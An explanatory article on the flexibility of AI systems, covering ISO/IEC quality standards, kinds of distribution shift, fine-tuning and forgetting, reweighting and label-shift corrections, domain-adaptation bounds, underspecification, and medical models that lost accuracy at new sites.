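# Flexibility of AI Systems: Modifying a Model for a New Environment and Keeping It Reliable

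## What flexibility means for a system that learns from data

The IEEE, a professional body for engineers that also writes technical standards, defines flexibility as "the ease with which a system or component can be modified" for applications or environments outside its original design (quoted in Squoring's glossary of software terms). An environment here is everything about the place, people, equipment, task and time of use that affects a system's inputs or what its outputs should be. A payroll program written for one country is flexible if programmers can easily adapt it for another.

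Unlike a payroll program, most current AI systems learn from examples how to turn inputs into outputs, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. This makes some modifications much easier, since developers can supply new examples rather than write new code, but it also makes the results of a modification harder to predict.

### Training, distribution shift and fine-tuning

A model, in machine learning, is a mathematical function that contains many adjustable numbers, its weights. Large language models have billions of them. Developers set the weights by training. They first collect training data, for example chest X-rays that radiologists have marked as showing pneumonia or not. A training program then runs the model on some of the examples, compares the outputs with the right answers, shifts each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks the error, and repeats this many times.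 In symbols, it looks for weights $w$ that make this average small:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{error}\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is its right answer and $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's output.

A low average error on the training examples is some evidence about how a model will perform on inputs that resemble them (in-distribution data), but very little about inputs that do not (out-of-distribution data). A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. For example, a model trained on X-rays from one hospital may be used at another that has a different make of scanner, older patients or more pneumonia. These are different kinds of shift with different remedies, but any of them can cause errors that go unnoticed. A conventional program in the wrong environment often stops with an error message, whereas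 a model given an unfamiliar X-ray still returns an answer in the usual format.

The usual repair is fine-tuning, in which developers take the trained model as a base model and train it further on examples from the new environment. Base models differ in their plasticity, the capacity to learn something new from further training. Developers may update all the weights, or they may freeze them and train a small added set, called an adapter. Either way, the sum above now runs over the new examples. Unless the developers mix in some old ones, no term penalises a mistake on a patient from the first hospital. Accuracy at that hospital can fall while the training error steadily improves, and researchers call this loss of earlier abilities forgetting.

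### Flexibility in the general software standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, maintain ISO/IEC 25010, a widely used list of software qualities. The current edition (ISO, 2023) names nine main characteristics and replaces the older "portability" with flexibility. According to arc42, a documentation project for software architects, the definition of flexibility covers changes in a product's requirements, its context of use and the system around it. A note to the definition divides context into a technical side (hardware, software and communications) and a non-technical side, which includes the social environment (users and tasks) and the physical environment, "such as climate and nature".

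For a trained model, most of the difficulty comes from the non-technical half of the new environment. The same weights give practically the same outputs on a server in Oslo as on one in Nairobi, but the patients in the two cities differ.

The standard divides flexibility into four parts, which the reference page *Flexibility* lists with short definitions:

- Adaptability is how effectively and efficiently people can adapt a product for other hardware, software or usage environments, or transfer it to them.
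- Scalability is how well it handles growing or shrinking workloads.
- Installability is how easily people can install and remove it.
- Replaceability is how well it can take over from another product that serves the same purpose in the same environment.

A model can do well on installability and scalability and still misread the new hospital's X-rays. Adaptability is the part that covers that failure.

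The standard also has a related characteristic, maintainability, which ISO defines as the capability of a product to be modified effectively and efficiently by its maintainers. Its notes count adaptation to a changed environment among the modifications. arc42 assigns developers' concerns, such as how easy the code is to analyse and change, to maintainability, and changes in the outside context to flexibility. That division works for a program that an administrator can adapt through a settings file, but less well for a trained model, where adapting to a new context often means changing the weights. The IEEE definition avoids the problem because it concerns only how easy the modification is, whoever makes it.

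### What the AI standard adds

A companion standard, ISO/IEC 25059, extends the list for AI systems. Its additions include functional adaptability, which it places under functional suitability (whether a product does what its users need), and robustness, which it places under reliability. Both sound like flexibility, but the standard classifies neither that way, as the table in arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059* shows.

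Functional adaptability is the degree to which a system can accurately draw information from data, or from the results of its own earlier actions, and use it in later predictions. A functionally adaptive system modifies itself, whereas flexibility concerns how easily people can modify a system. The system does not have to learn continuously to adapt. The 2025 draft revision, which the European standards body CEN circulated as *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, gives the example of a system that switches between classification models in response to events in its environment.

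The draft also warns that, in some systems, a high degree of functional adaptability makes unhelpful outcomes more likely. ISO (2022), a draft of the first edition, had already included this warning and explained the mechanism. When a system makes a choice under high uncertainty, the record of that choice becomes data, and the data then reinforce the choice. Suppose a system screens job applicants and retrains on the careers of those it put forward. If it begins with a weak and mistaken preference for one university, it collects evidence mainly about that university's graduates and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. The 2022 draft says this process can strengthen a human bias. It adds that a continuously learning system can give different results for the same inputs, so a test passed in March may not show how the system behaves in June.

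The revision had not been published as a finished standard by autumn 2026. National bodies voted on the draft from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026. ISO still listed it as under development in June, and in September arc42 described it as a final draft that "will replace" the 2023 edition. CEN gives July 2027 as the date for the European version.

### A flexible algorithm, model or system

A learning system has several parts, and one may be flexible while another is not. Habibullah, Gay and Horkoff (2022), in *Non-Functional Requirements for Machine Learning*, took a list of qualities that practitioners had mentioned in interviews and asked whether each could apply to the training data, the learning algorithm, the trained model, its results or the whole system. They concluded that flexibility makes sense for the algorithm, the model and the whole system. They could not work out what it would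 mean for data or results to be flexible, although people can reuse both.

Their definitions differ in what has to stay untouched:

- A flexible algorithm copes with changed demands without significant reprogramming. The same training program might produce a pneumonia model from X-rays and a melanoma model from photographs of skin.
- A flexible model responds usefully to changed inputs and contexts without retraining. The pneumonia model might read images from a new scanner as they are.
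- A flexible system copes without extensive reprogramming or retraining. The hospital's software might let staff send images from the new scanner to a radiologist, or swap in another model.

The second definition is awkward because the IEEE definition is about modification, and most engineers would call a model that copes with new inputs without modification robust. Retrainability, the ability to re-run a model's training process on new data, is the quality in the same list closest to the IEEE sense. The interviewed practitioners had called it important. Yet when Habibullah and colleagues searched Scopus, a large database of research papers, they found no publications under that name and 1,732 results for "domain adaptation", the use of a model in a different but related domain. They suspect that researchers discuss retrainability in other terms, which seems right.

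They call their sorting a starting point. It is based on their experience and on the titles and abstracts of sampled papers. "Flexibility" was also an ambiguous search term. Of 50 sampled papers that mentioned it, the three judged 23 relevant, with only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement).

### Flexibility as a cost

Someone choosing between two systems based on their flexibility needs a way to quantify it. In *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, Mayer, Sotto and Garcke (2022) offer a formalism meant to cover neural networks, factories and living organisms. They informally define a flexible system as one that adapts easily from one task to a related one and copes with a diversity of tasks.

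They define a task as a tuple $T=(E,F,t,P)$. $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, $F$ contains the states that the requirements allow, $t$ maps each starting state to the desired result, and $P$ measures whether the performance is good enough. In their example of throwing a ball into a basket, a new position on the court, a crosswind or a rule that the ball may not touch the rim each makes a different task. By the same reasoning, detecting pneumonia at a second hospital is a new task even though the goal has not changed.

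A configuration $\gamma$ is one setting of everything adjustable in the system $S$. For a neural network, that means its weights. Two costs follow:

- The reconfiguration cost $c^{\text{reco}}(S,\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$ is the cost of switching between two known configurations, such as loading a second file of weights or changing the tools on a machine.
- The adaptation cost $c^{\text{ada}}(S,\gamma,T)$ is the cost of starting from $\gamma$, finding a configuration that performs the new task $T$, and moving to it. It includes labelled examples, computation and failed attempts. If the system cannot find a suitable configuration, the cost is infinite.

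When a learning system adapts, finding a new solution usually takes most of the effort and switching to it takes almost none, so the starting point matters a great deal. A model that has already performed related tasks may begin close to a good solution. Mayer and colleagues note that if the earlier tasks are unrelated to the new one, the experience can make the search worse than starting at random.

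They define adaptability as the negative of the expected adaptation cost, averaged over random new tasks and random histories of earlier ones. They expect adaptability to rise as the history grows, towards a ceiling where the system has nothing left to learn and only the cost of switching remains. The expected cost is infinite if any task that could be drawn is impossible for the system.

The second half of their definition, task diversity, assumes a fixed budget. The simplest version counts how many tasks the system can adapt to and perform before the budget runs out. A finer version gives more credit for moving between dissimilar tasks, so going from X-rays to skin photographs counts for more than going from one hospital to the next. This requires a measure of how related two tasks are, and they concede that nobody can define this measure rigorously in advance.

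Each of these quantities depends on which tasks are chosen and how likely each task is, so a claim that a system is flexible is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks.

### Counting what the modification destroyed

Adaptation cost measures only what it takes to get the system to perform the new task. It doesn't include changes in how well the system performs the old tasks, so it can hide a large loss there.

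Three pneumonia models are each correct for 92% of patients at the hospital where their developers trained them, and for 75% at a new one. The new hospital requires 90%, so developers fine-tune all three until they reach it. Model A needs 2,000 labelled cases and loses 10 percentage points of accuracy at the old hospital. Model B needs 500 cases and loses 1 point. Model C needs 300 and loses 15.

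| | Labelled cases | New hospital | Old hospital | Average, equal patient numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2,000 | 75% → 90% | 92% → 82% | 83.5% → 86% |
| Model B | 500 | 75% → 90% | 92% → 91% | 83.5% → 90.5% |
| Model C | 300 | 75% → 90% | 92% → 77% | 83.5% → 83.5% |

B is better than A on both counts. Judged by adaptation cost alone, C is the most flexible of the three, even though its fine-tuning raised accuracy by 15 points at the new hospital and lowered it by 15 at the old one. If the old hospital treats twice as many patients as the new one, A also does net harm. Its 10-point loss at the old hospital then counts twice against its 15-point gain at the new one, so average accuracy falls by about 1.7 points, while B still raises it by about 4.3.

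The hospitals could keep both the original weights for the old site and the fine-tuned weights for the new one, so that the loss at the old site would never affect a patient. In the formalism, each switch between them would incur only a reconfiguration cost. This is often sensible when staff always know which environment a case belongs to, but it requires testing and monitoring a second model, and it fails when environments mix. For example, the operator of a general-purpose chatbot cannot tell in advance which of its earlier abilities the next user will need.

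If one model has to serve both hospitals, the formalism can account for lost performance at the old one by including it in the task definition. For example, the new task could be "at least 90% at both hospitals". Model B then meets it with 500 cases. Model A has not met it and would need an unknown number of cases above 2,000, possibly infinitely many.

Other engineers include retention in the idea of flexibility itself. The systems-engineering reference SEBoK's *Adaptability (glossary)* quotes a 2006 definition by Wasson in which a system must adjust to a new operating environment with "a minimal degree of degradation" to its performance. arc42 lists measures for evaluating a change, taken from the software architects Bass and colleagues, which include effort, elapsed time, money, the effect on other qualities and the number of new defects. A usable claim about Model B would therefore say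 that it reaches 90% accuracy at the new hospital with 500 labelled cases and loses 1 point at the old one. The claim should also name any other properties that were checked, because fine-tuning can damage more than accuracy.

### Flexibility, robustness and reliability

Robustness, reliability and flexibility are different properties of a system, although in everyday speech people use all three words to mean that it is good. A buyer who asks about the wrong property may get an accurate but useless answer.

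Robustness is how well a system keeps giving correct results when conditions change and nobody modifies it. arc42 describes it as insensitivity to changes in the surroundings. CEN's draft requires correctness "under any circumstances". No real system meets that standard, so in practice a claim of robustness needs to list the circumstances it covers. The 2022 draft provides a starting list of unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid inputs, external interference and harsh conditions. Mayer and colleagues also count a system as robust if it keeps working by changing its own configuration, so under their definition flexible parts can make the whole system robust. They also point out that a system is robust when many different configurations produce the same behaviour, but this makes it harder to find new behaviour by searching among configurations.

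Reliability is how consistently a system does what people require of it, under stated conditions and over a stated period. According to ISO's note on the term, software does not wear out, but its reliability suffers from faults in requirements, design and implementation, "or from contextual changes". A model whose weights never change can therefore become less reliable as the patients or scanners around it change. Moving the model to a new hospital changes the conditions at once, so a reliability figure from the old hospital is weak evidence of how reliable the model will be at the new one.

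A system can be flexible, robust or reliable without being either of the other two. A speech recogniser that learns a new accent from an hour of recordings is flexible. It is not robust if its accuracy collapses on every accent it has not yet learned, and it is not reliable if it transcribes the same recording differently from one day to the next. An X-ray model that is equally accurate on six makes of scanner is robust, but it is not reliable if its server crashes twice a week, and it is not flexible if its vendor allows no retraining. A factory camera might be reliable, inspecting a single part under a single lamp for years with hardly an error, yet fail under a different lamp and need replacing with a new system for a different part.

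## Describing how the new environment differs

Before anyone tests or modifies a model for a new environment, they should write down what will change there. A description like "different patients" is too vague to act on. Suppose a model that detects pneumonia in X-rays is moved to a new hospital. If the only change is that pneumonia is rarer there, a short formula can correct the model's scores without any newly labelled X-rays. But if the doctors there define pneumonia differently, the problem can be found only with newly labelled X-rays.

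### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be an input and $y$ its right answer, and write $p$ for frequencies in the old environment and $q$ for frequencies in the new one. The frequency of each pair of input and answer splits in two ways:

$$p(x,y)=p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$$

Each kind of shift changes one of these factors:

- Covariate shift: $q(x)\neq p(x)$, while $q(y\mid x)=p(y\mid x)$. The inputs change, but any given input keeps its right answer. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.
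- Label shift: $q(y)\neq p(y)$, while $q(x\mid y)=p(x\mid y)$. Some answers become more common, but the inputs that go with each answer look as they did before. During an outbreak more patients have pneumonia, but an infected lung looks the same on an X-ray as it did in summer.
- Concept shift: $q(y\mid x)\neq p(y\mid x)$, in the strict definition with $q(x)=p(x)$. The same input now has a different right answer. One person marks a weekly newsletter as spam, and a colleague reads every issue.

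Covariate shift and label shift are easy to confuse, because a change in how common a disease is also changes what a symptom means. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a cough, which is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but much stronger evidence during an epidemic. Someone who assumed covariate shift would leave the model's estimate for coughing patients unchanged, making it too low. The paper suggests assuming label shift when the answer causes the input, as diseases cause symptoms, and covariate shift when the input causes the answer. Often neither assumption is enough alone, and *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses cases in which both shifts happen together, such as a hospital with older patients and less pneumonia.

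| | Can unlabelled new data reveal it? | Can developers correct it without new labels? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Yes, by comparing old and new inputs | Sometimes, by reweighting old cases that resemble the new ones |
| Label shift | Yes, by comparing how often the model gives each answer | Yes, if the old data include every answer and the model can tell them apart |
| Concept shift | No, if the inputs look the same | No |

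Concept shift is perhaps the hardest kind of shift to adapt to because it changes $p(y\mid x)$, which is what the model was trained to estimate (*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, 2025).

Using the table requires already knowing which shift has occurred, and unlabelled data often isn't enough to tell. In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a model diagnoses pneumonia in 0.1% of patients for months, and then in 5% of them one week in January. The model has not changed, so the inputs must have. The cause could be an outbreak or a new scanner whose images lead the model to diagnose pneumonia more often. Without some assumption about what the two environments have in common, correcting the model is impossible.

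### The same test at a lower prevalence

Suppose a pneumonia test has 90% sensitivity (it raises an alarm for 90% of patients who have pneumonia) and 90% specificity (it raises none for 90% of those who don't). A clinic where 10% of patients have pneumonia passes the test on to one where 2% do. If this is pure label shift, sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For every 10,000 patients:

| | Old clinic, 10% ill | New clinic, 2% ill |
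|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 1,000 | 200 |
| Correct alarms | 900 | 180 |
| False alarms | 900 | 980 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |

Half of the program's alarms were correct at the old clinic, but fewer than one in six are correct at the new one. Its overall accuracy is the same at both, because it is equally accurate on ill and healthy patients, so a change in their proportions has no effect. Accuracy is also a poor measure here because a program that never raised an alarm would be 98% accurate at the new clinic.

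Accuracy also changes with prevalence when sensitivity and specificity are unequal. In a study of 30 medical image tasks, *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that accuracy figures were off by up to 0.41, on a scale from 0 to 1, after the prevalence changed, and that decision thresholds failed to transfer.

The correction follows from Bayes' rule. Under label shift, the X-ray itself is as strong a piece of evidence as before, so only the prior odds (the odds of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray) need replacing:

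$$\frac{q(\text{ill}\mid x)}{q(\text{well}\mid x)}=\frac{p(\text{ill}\mid x)}{p(\text{well}\mid x)}\times\frac{q(\text{ill})/p(\text{ill})}{q(\text{well})/p(\text{well})}$$

In this example the last factor is $(0.02/0.10)/(0.98/0.90)\approx 0.184$. A score of 0.50 means odds of 1 to 1. Multiplying by 0.184 gives odds of 0.184 to 1, which is a probability of $0.184/1.184\approx 0.155$. A score of 0.90 becomes about 0.62. If the new clinic wants an alarm only when pneumonia is more likely than not, it must raise the threshold on the original scores from 0.50 to about 0.845.

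This takes one multiplication per patient and no retraining. It leaves the ranking of patients unchanged, so it can't make the model better at telling ill patients from healthy ones. It also requires the old scores to have been calibrated. For example, about half of the patients who scored 0.50 at the old clinic must have had pneumonia.

### Estimating the new prevalence without labels

The new clinic may not know its prevalence. Lipton and colleagues show how to recover it from the model's own outputs. If $\pi$ is the unknown prevalence, the share of patients who set off an alarm is

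$$a=0.9\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi=\frac{a-0.1}{0.8}.$$

At the new clinic the test raises an alarm for 11.6% of patients, so $\pi=0.016/0.8=2\%$. With more than two possible answers, the same reasoning gives a set of linear equations. Their coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true answer, which developers can fill in from old labelled data.

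This method can work even if the model is inaccurate or uncalibrated, but label shift must hold at least approximately. Every answer that occurs in the new environment must also occur in the old data, and the confusion matrix must be invertible. For a test with two answers, invertibility means that the test must flag ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones.

Small samples make the prevalence estimate imprecise. With 1,000 unlabelled patients, the alarm rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Dividing by 0.8 gives a standard error of about 1.3 points for the prevalence estimate, which is too large when the true prevalence is 2%. With 10,000 patients, the standard error of the prevalence estimate falls to about 0.4 points.

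Lipton and colleagues also warn that correcting a model when no shift has occurred can damage it. They recommend first testing whether the model's outputs have changed, and correcting only if they have. They also suggest checking the label-shift assumption by reweighting the old inputs by the estimated change in prevalence and seeing whether they now resemble the new inputs. If the cause was a new scanner instead, the reweighted inputs probably won't resemble the new ones.

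### Reweighting old cases

The standard correction for covariate shift is importance weighting, in which each old case counts in proportion to how much more common its kind is in the new environment. It rests on an identity:

$$\sum_x q(x)\,\text{error}(x)=\sum_x p(x)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\,\text{error}(x)$$

The left side is the average error in the new environment. The right side needs only old cases, each multiplied by the weight $q(x)/p(x)$.

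Suppose 80% of patients at the old hospital are under 60, compared with 40% at the new one. Each age group's weight is its share of patients at the new hospital divided by its share at the old one, which is $0.4/0.8=0.5$ for younger patients and $0.6/0.2=3$ for older ones. If the model is wrong for 5% of younger patients and 15% of older ones, its error at the old hospital is 7%. The weighted estimate for the new hospital is $0.8\times0.5\times5\%+0.2\times3\times15\%=11\%$. Developers can also use these weights in training, which makes the model somewhat more accurate for older patients and somewhat less accurate for younger ones.

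Weighting makes the average less precise even when the weights are exactly right, because a few heavily weighted cases dominate it. In this example, 1,000 old patients provide only about as much information as 500 equally weighted ones.

Developers can find the weights for two age groups by counting, but they usually have to estimate them when there are many variables. One way is to train a classifier to guess whether a case comes from the old or the new environment, then use its odds to calculate the weights. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) uses this approach to predict student outcomes. Estimating weights for images is much harder because, in principle, every pixel is a variable. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) calls it extremely challenging even to approximate the joint distribution of all the pixels.

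Importance weighting fails where the old data do not cover the new environment. If 20% of the new hospital's patients are children and the old hospital treated none, $p(x)$ is zero for children and their weight is undefined. If the old data contain two children among 1,000 patients, each gets a weight of 100, and the estimate for a fifth of the new hospital's patients depends on two X-rays. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops an estimator for weights with no upper limit, but it still needs some old cases to weight.

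A common compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). A power of one half would reduce the children's weight from 100 to 10. This makes the result more stable but leaves children under-represented. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that picking a single power ignores uncertainty about how much correction is right, and instead averages over models with different degrees of correction.

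### A bound on the error in the new environment

How badly could a model do in an environment where nobody has labelled anything yet? Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit for models that choose between two answers. For every model $h$ in a class of models $\mathcal{H}$, with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}+4\sqrt{\frac{2d\log(2m')+\log(2/\delta)}{m'}}+\lambda$$

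- $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the model's error rate in the new environment (the "target"), which is what developers want to know.
- $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is its error rate in the old environment (the "source"). Developers can estimate it from old labelled data.
- $\hat d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is the divergence between old and new inputs. To approximate it, developers mix the two sets of unlabelled inputs and train a classifier to tell them apart. The divergence is 0 if the classifier can do no better than chance and 2 if it makes no mistakes. The subscript limits the comparison to differences that could make two models in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree.
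- The square root is an allowance for chance. It shrinks as the number $m'$ of unlabelled inputs from each environment grows, and it increases with $d$, the VC dimension, which measures how many different patterns models in $\mathcal{H}$ can fit.
- $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error, old plus new, that any single model in $\mathcal{H}$ could achieve.

Measuring $\lambda$ requires right answers from the new environment. Suppose two colleagues receive exactly the same email, and 10% of it consists of newsletters that one considers spam and the other wants. A filter trained for the first colleague makes no mistakes on that colleague's email, so its old error is 0. The divergence is also 0 because the emails are identical, and with enough email the allowance for chance is close to 0. The filter is still wrong about 10% of the second colleague's email, and in the bound $\lambda$ accounts for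 all of that error.

Unlabelled data can therefore reveal a possible problem in a new environment, but can't show that a model is safe to use there. Ben-David and colleagues assume that $\lambda$ is small, which is reasonable if people in both environments would give the same answers. Someone has to check this by labelling new cases.

The bound is rarely useful as a number. Even for a very simple class ($d=10$), the allowance for chance alone is about 0.20 with 100,000 unlabelled inputs from each environment and $\delta=0.05$. If a classifier can separate old from new inputs perfectly, half the divergence is 1 and the bound permits any error rate. A harmless difference can cause this, such as a logo that one make of scanner prints in the corner of its images.

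Later theorists replaced $\lambda$ with an explicit term for concept shift, the average difference between the old and new labelling rules. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that this term has no definite value when the old data do not cover the new environment. For example, if the old hospital never saw a child, its labelling rule is undefined for children. The paper instead uses a method called optimal transport to pair old cases with nearby new ones, then compares the labels within each pair. The resulting bound adds the distance between the paired inputs and the difference between their labels, each scaled by how sharply the model's error can change. Developers can estimate both, but only with labelled cases from the new environment.

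### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A description of the environment is not enough to predict how a model will behave there, because two models with the same test score may have learned different things. A model may have learned shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) cite a skin cancer model that relied on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks were informative in the training data, so any model that scored as high as possible had to use them.

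D'Amour and colleagues identified a separate problem, underspecification, in which the same training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the old environment but behave differently in a new one. They illustrate it with a standard model of epidemics. In the first weeks, infections grow at a rate of $\beta-1/D$, where $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ is how many days people stay infectious. The early data determine only this difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 with 10 infectious days and a rate of 0.7 with 2 days both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early data equally well. At the peak, though, about 30% of the population is infected at once in the first case and about 4.5% in the second.

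Models that score almost the same on ordinary test data can perform differently in a new environment. "Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" reports an experiment with 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. On ordinary test photographs, they averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict how well it would handle damaged ones.

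They also fine-tuned ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in retinal photographs, again changing only the random starting point. The copies varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The sample from that camera had only 287 images, but chance alone was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007).

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a much larger spread after fine-tuning. They trained 278 small language models on synthetic statements about the positions of cities, changing only the random seed, and the final training losses all fell within 5% of each other. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between lines that join cities, using cities from the same part of the world. On questions that combined cities from different parts, accuracy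 ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Only 2 of the 27 models with the lowest initial loss were among the 15 that generalised well, about as many as a random pick would give. The setting is artificial, and a spread this wide may not occur in large commercial models.

A shortcut that works on the old data will tend to appear in every trained copy of a model, so examining one copy may be enough to find it. With underspecification, a result for one copy is weak evidence about another, even if the developers trained both with the same code and data. A hospital that tests a model on its new camera and later receives a retrained version should therefore repeat the test.

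### Learning where the data came from

Developers often combine data from several sources to make a model more robust, but this can create a new shortcut. If one source contains many more positive cases than another, a model can learn to identify the source and guess the answer from it. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the relationship between source and answer then changes, which they call provenance shift. In symbols, $q(y\mid z)\neq p(y\mid z)$, where $y$ is the answer, $z$ is the source, and $p$ and $q$ are the distributions in training and in the new environment.

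In one example, a model looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two hospitals. The first hospital deliberately chose training notes with many such mentions, but once the model is in use, the hospital sends all its notes. The model may have learned that an abbreviation peculiar to that hospital predicts substance abuse. If so, it will overreport substance abuse there.

To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model from 2018, on three tasks that each combined two sources. In training, positive examples made up about 20% of one source and 80% of the other. They reversed these proportions in the test. In both training and test, half of all examples were positive and each source supplied half of the examples, so monitoring only those two totals would not have revealed the change.

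The accuracy figures are for the group of texts where the model did worst. Down-sampling, in the last column, means discarding training examples until the source no longer predicts the answer.

| Task | Standard training | With down-sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse in clinical notes | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Death in hospital | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Hate speech | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Down-sampling had the best average of all the methods compared, including over a dozen more elaborate ones. But when predicting deaths in hospital, its accuracy in the worst group was still below the 0.50 that coin-flipping would give.

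Accuracy under the old proportions was a poor guide to accuracy under the new ones, but the size of the shift accounted for 86% to 97% of the variation in worst-group accuracy, depending on the task. Developers who know the source of each example can therefore vary the proportions before release, measure how quickly accuracy falls, and estimate the effect of a given change. The experiments covered only two sources at a time, two possible answers and one direction of shift, and larger language models may respond differently.

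### What to record

A description of the move from one environment to another should include:

- the equipment, people, language, season and software that produce the inputs, with the share of each in the old data and the expected share in the new environment
- any kind of input that is common in the new environment and rare or absent in the old data, which developers must either collect or exclude from the operating scope (the conditions in which the system is approved to work)
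- how common each answer was in the training data, how common it will be in the new environment, and where the second figure comes from
- who decides the right answer in each environment and by what definition, with a sample of new cases that people in the new environment have labelled
- the source of every training example, and how common each answer is within each source
- how many copies of the model the developers trained with different seeds, and which copy each test result belongs to
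- which kind of shift any planned correction assumes, and what evidence supports that assumption

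## Testing the unmodified model in the new environment

Developers should run the model in the new environment before they change anything. If it already meets the requirement, modifying it adds risk for no benefit. Otherwise, the result is the baseline for judging any later modification.

The most direct test compares the model's answers with labels from people in the new environment. Developers draw the cases at random from those the model would handle in use, and the labelers work without seeing the model's answers. Developers should report results separately for each important group of cases and each kind of error, because a serious failure in one may not show in the average.

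### Labelled tests in medicine

One well-known failure was a sepsis model from Epic, which sells patient-record software to hospitals. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the model scores each patient's risk of it. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 2021, when hundreds of hospitals were already using the model, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on 38,455 stays at their own hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm for 18% of stays, but only 12% of those alarms were correct, and it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis.

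Newer medical models can also lose much of their accuracy in a new environment. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) tested 15 image models on photographs of white blood cells. They kept each model's weights fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, using 70% of a dataset of 10,298 images from one type of microscope. They then tested each classifier on the remaining images and on three datasets from other laboratories and equipment, one of which included smartphone photographs. They measured performance with macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1, gives each of five cell types equal weight, and penalises both missed cells and false identifications.

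| Image model | Old dataset | Matek | MLL23 | Raabin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DinoBloom-L | 0.997 | 0.648 | 0.552 | 0.385 |
| RedDino | 0.994 | 0.544 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| DINOv2-B | 0.991 | 0.595 | 0.650 | 0.444 |
| Average of all 15 | 0.990 | 0.518 | 0.555 | 0.347 |

On average, the score fell by about half. DinoBloom-L, a model made for blood cells, scored best on the old dataset but came tenth of 15 on MLL23, even though its original training had included images from all three new datasets. A smaller version, DinoBloom-B, misclassified 57% of the lymphocytes in MLL23 as neutrophils, another type of white blood cell.

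### Accuracy on the line

In 2021, *Accuracy on the Line* seemed to show that developers could predict which model would do best in a new environment from the old test scores alone. Miller, Taori and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models on several image tasks and tested each one on old and new data. For each pair of datasets, they plotted each model as a point, with old accuracy on the horizontal axis and new accuracy on the vertical. In many of the plots, the points fell almost exactly on a straight line.

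To get straight lines, they rescaled both axes with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It maps 50% to 0, about 84% to 1 and about 98% to 2, which stretches the crowded region near 100%. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{new}})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{old}})+b.$$

One pair consisted of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object, and CIFAR-10.2, a later collection assembled in a similar way. All 1,060 models were less accurate on the new photographs, but their ranking barely changed, and the line explained 99.7% of the variation ($R^2=0.997$). With one published estimate of the line ($a=0.768$, $b=-0.287$), a model with 90% accuracy on the old photographs should have about 76% on the new ones, and a model with 95% should have about 84%.

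The line also fitted satellite images from later years ($R^2=0.984$). Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. This was much more regular than theory suggested, since bounds like the one by Ben-David and colleagues allow two models with equal old scores to differ widely on new data. A developer could reasonably conclude that the best way to do well in a new environment was to raise the old score.

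Miller and colleagues had already found exceptions, the clearest in Camelyon17, a set of tissue images used to test how well models detect breast cancer. Models that were 95% accurate at the hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95% accurate at a hospital they had not seen. Averaging the accuracy of each type of model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, so the random seed did not fully explain it.

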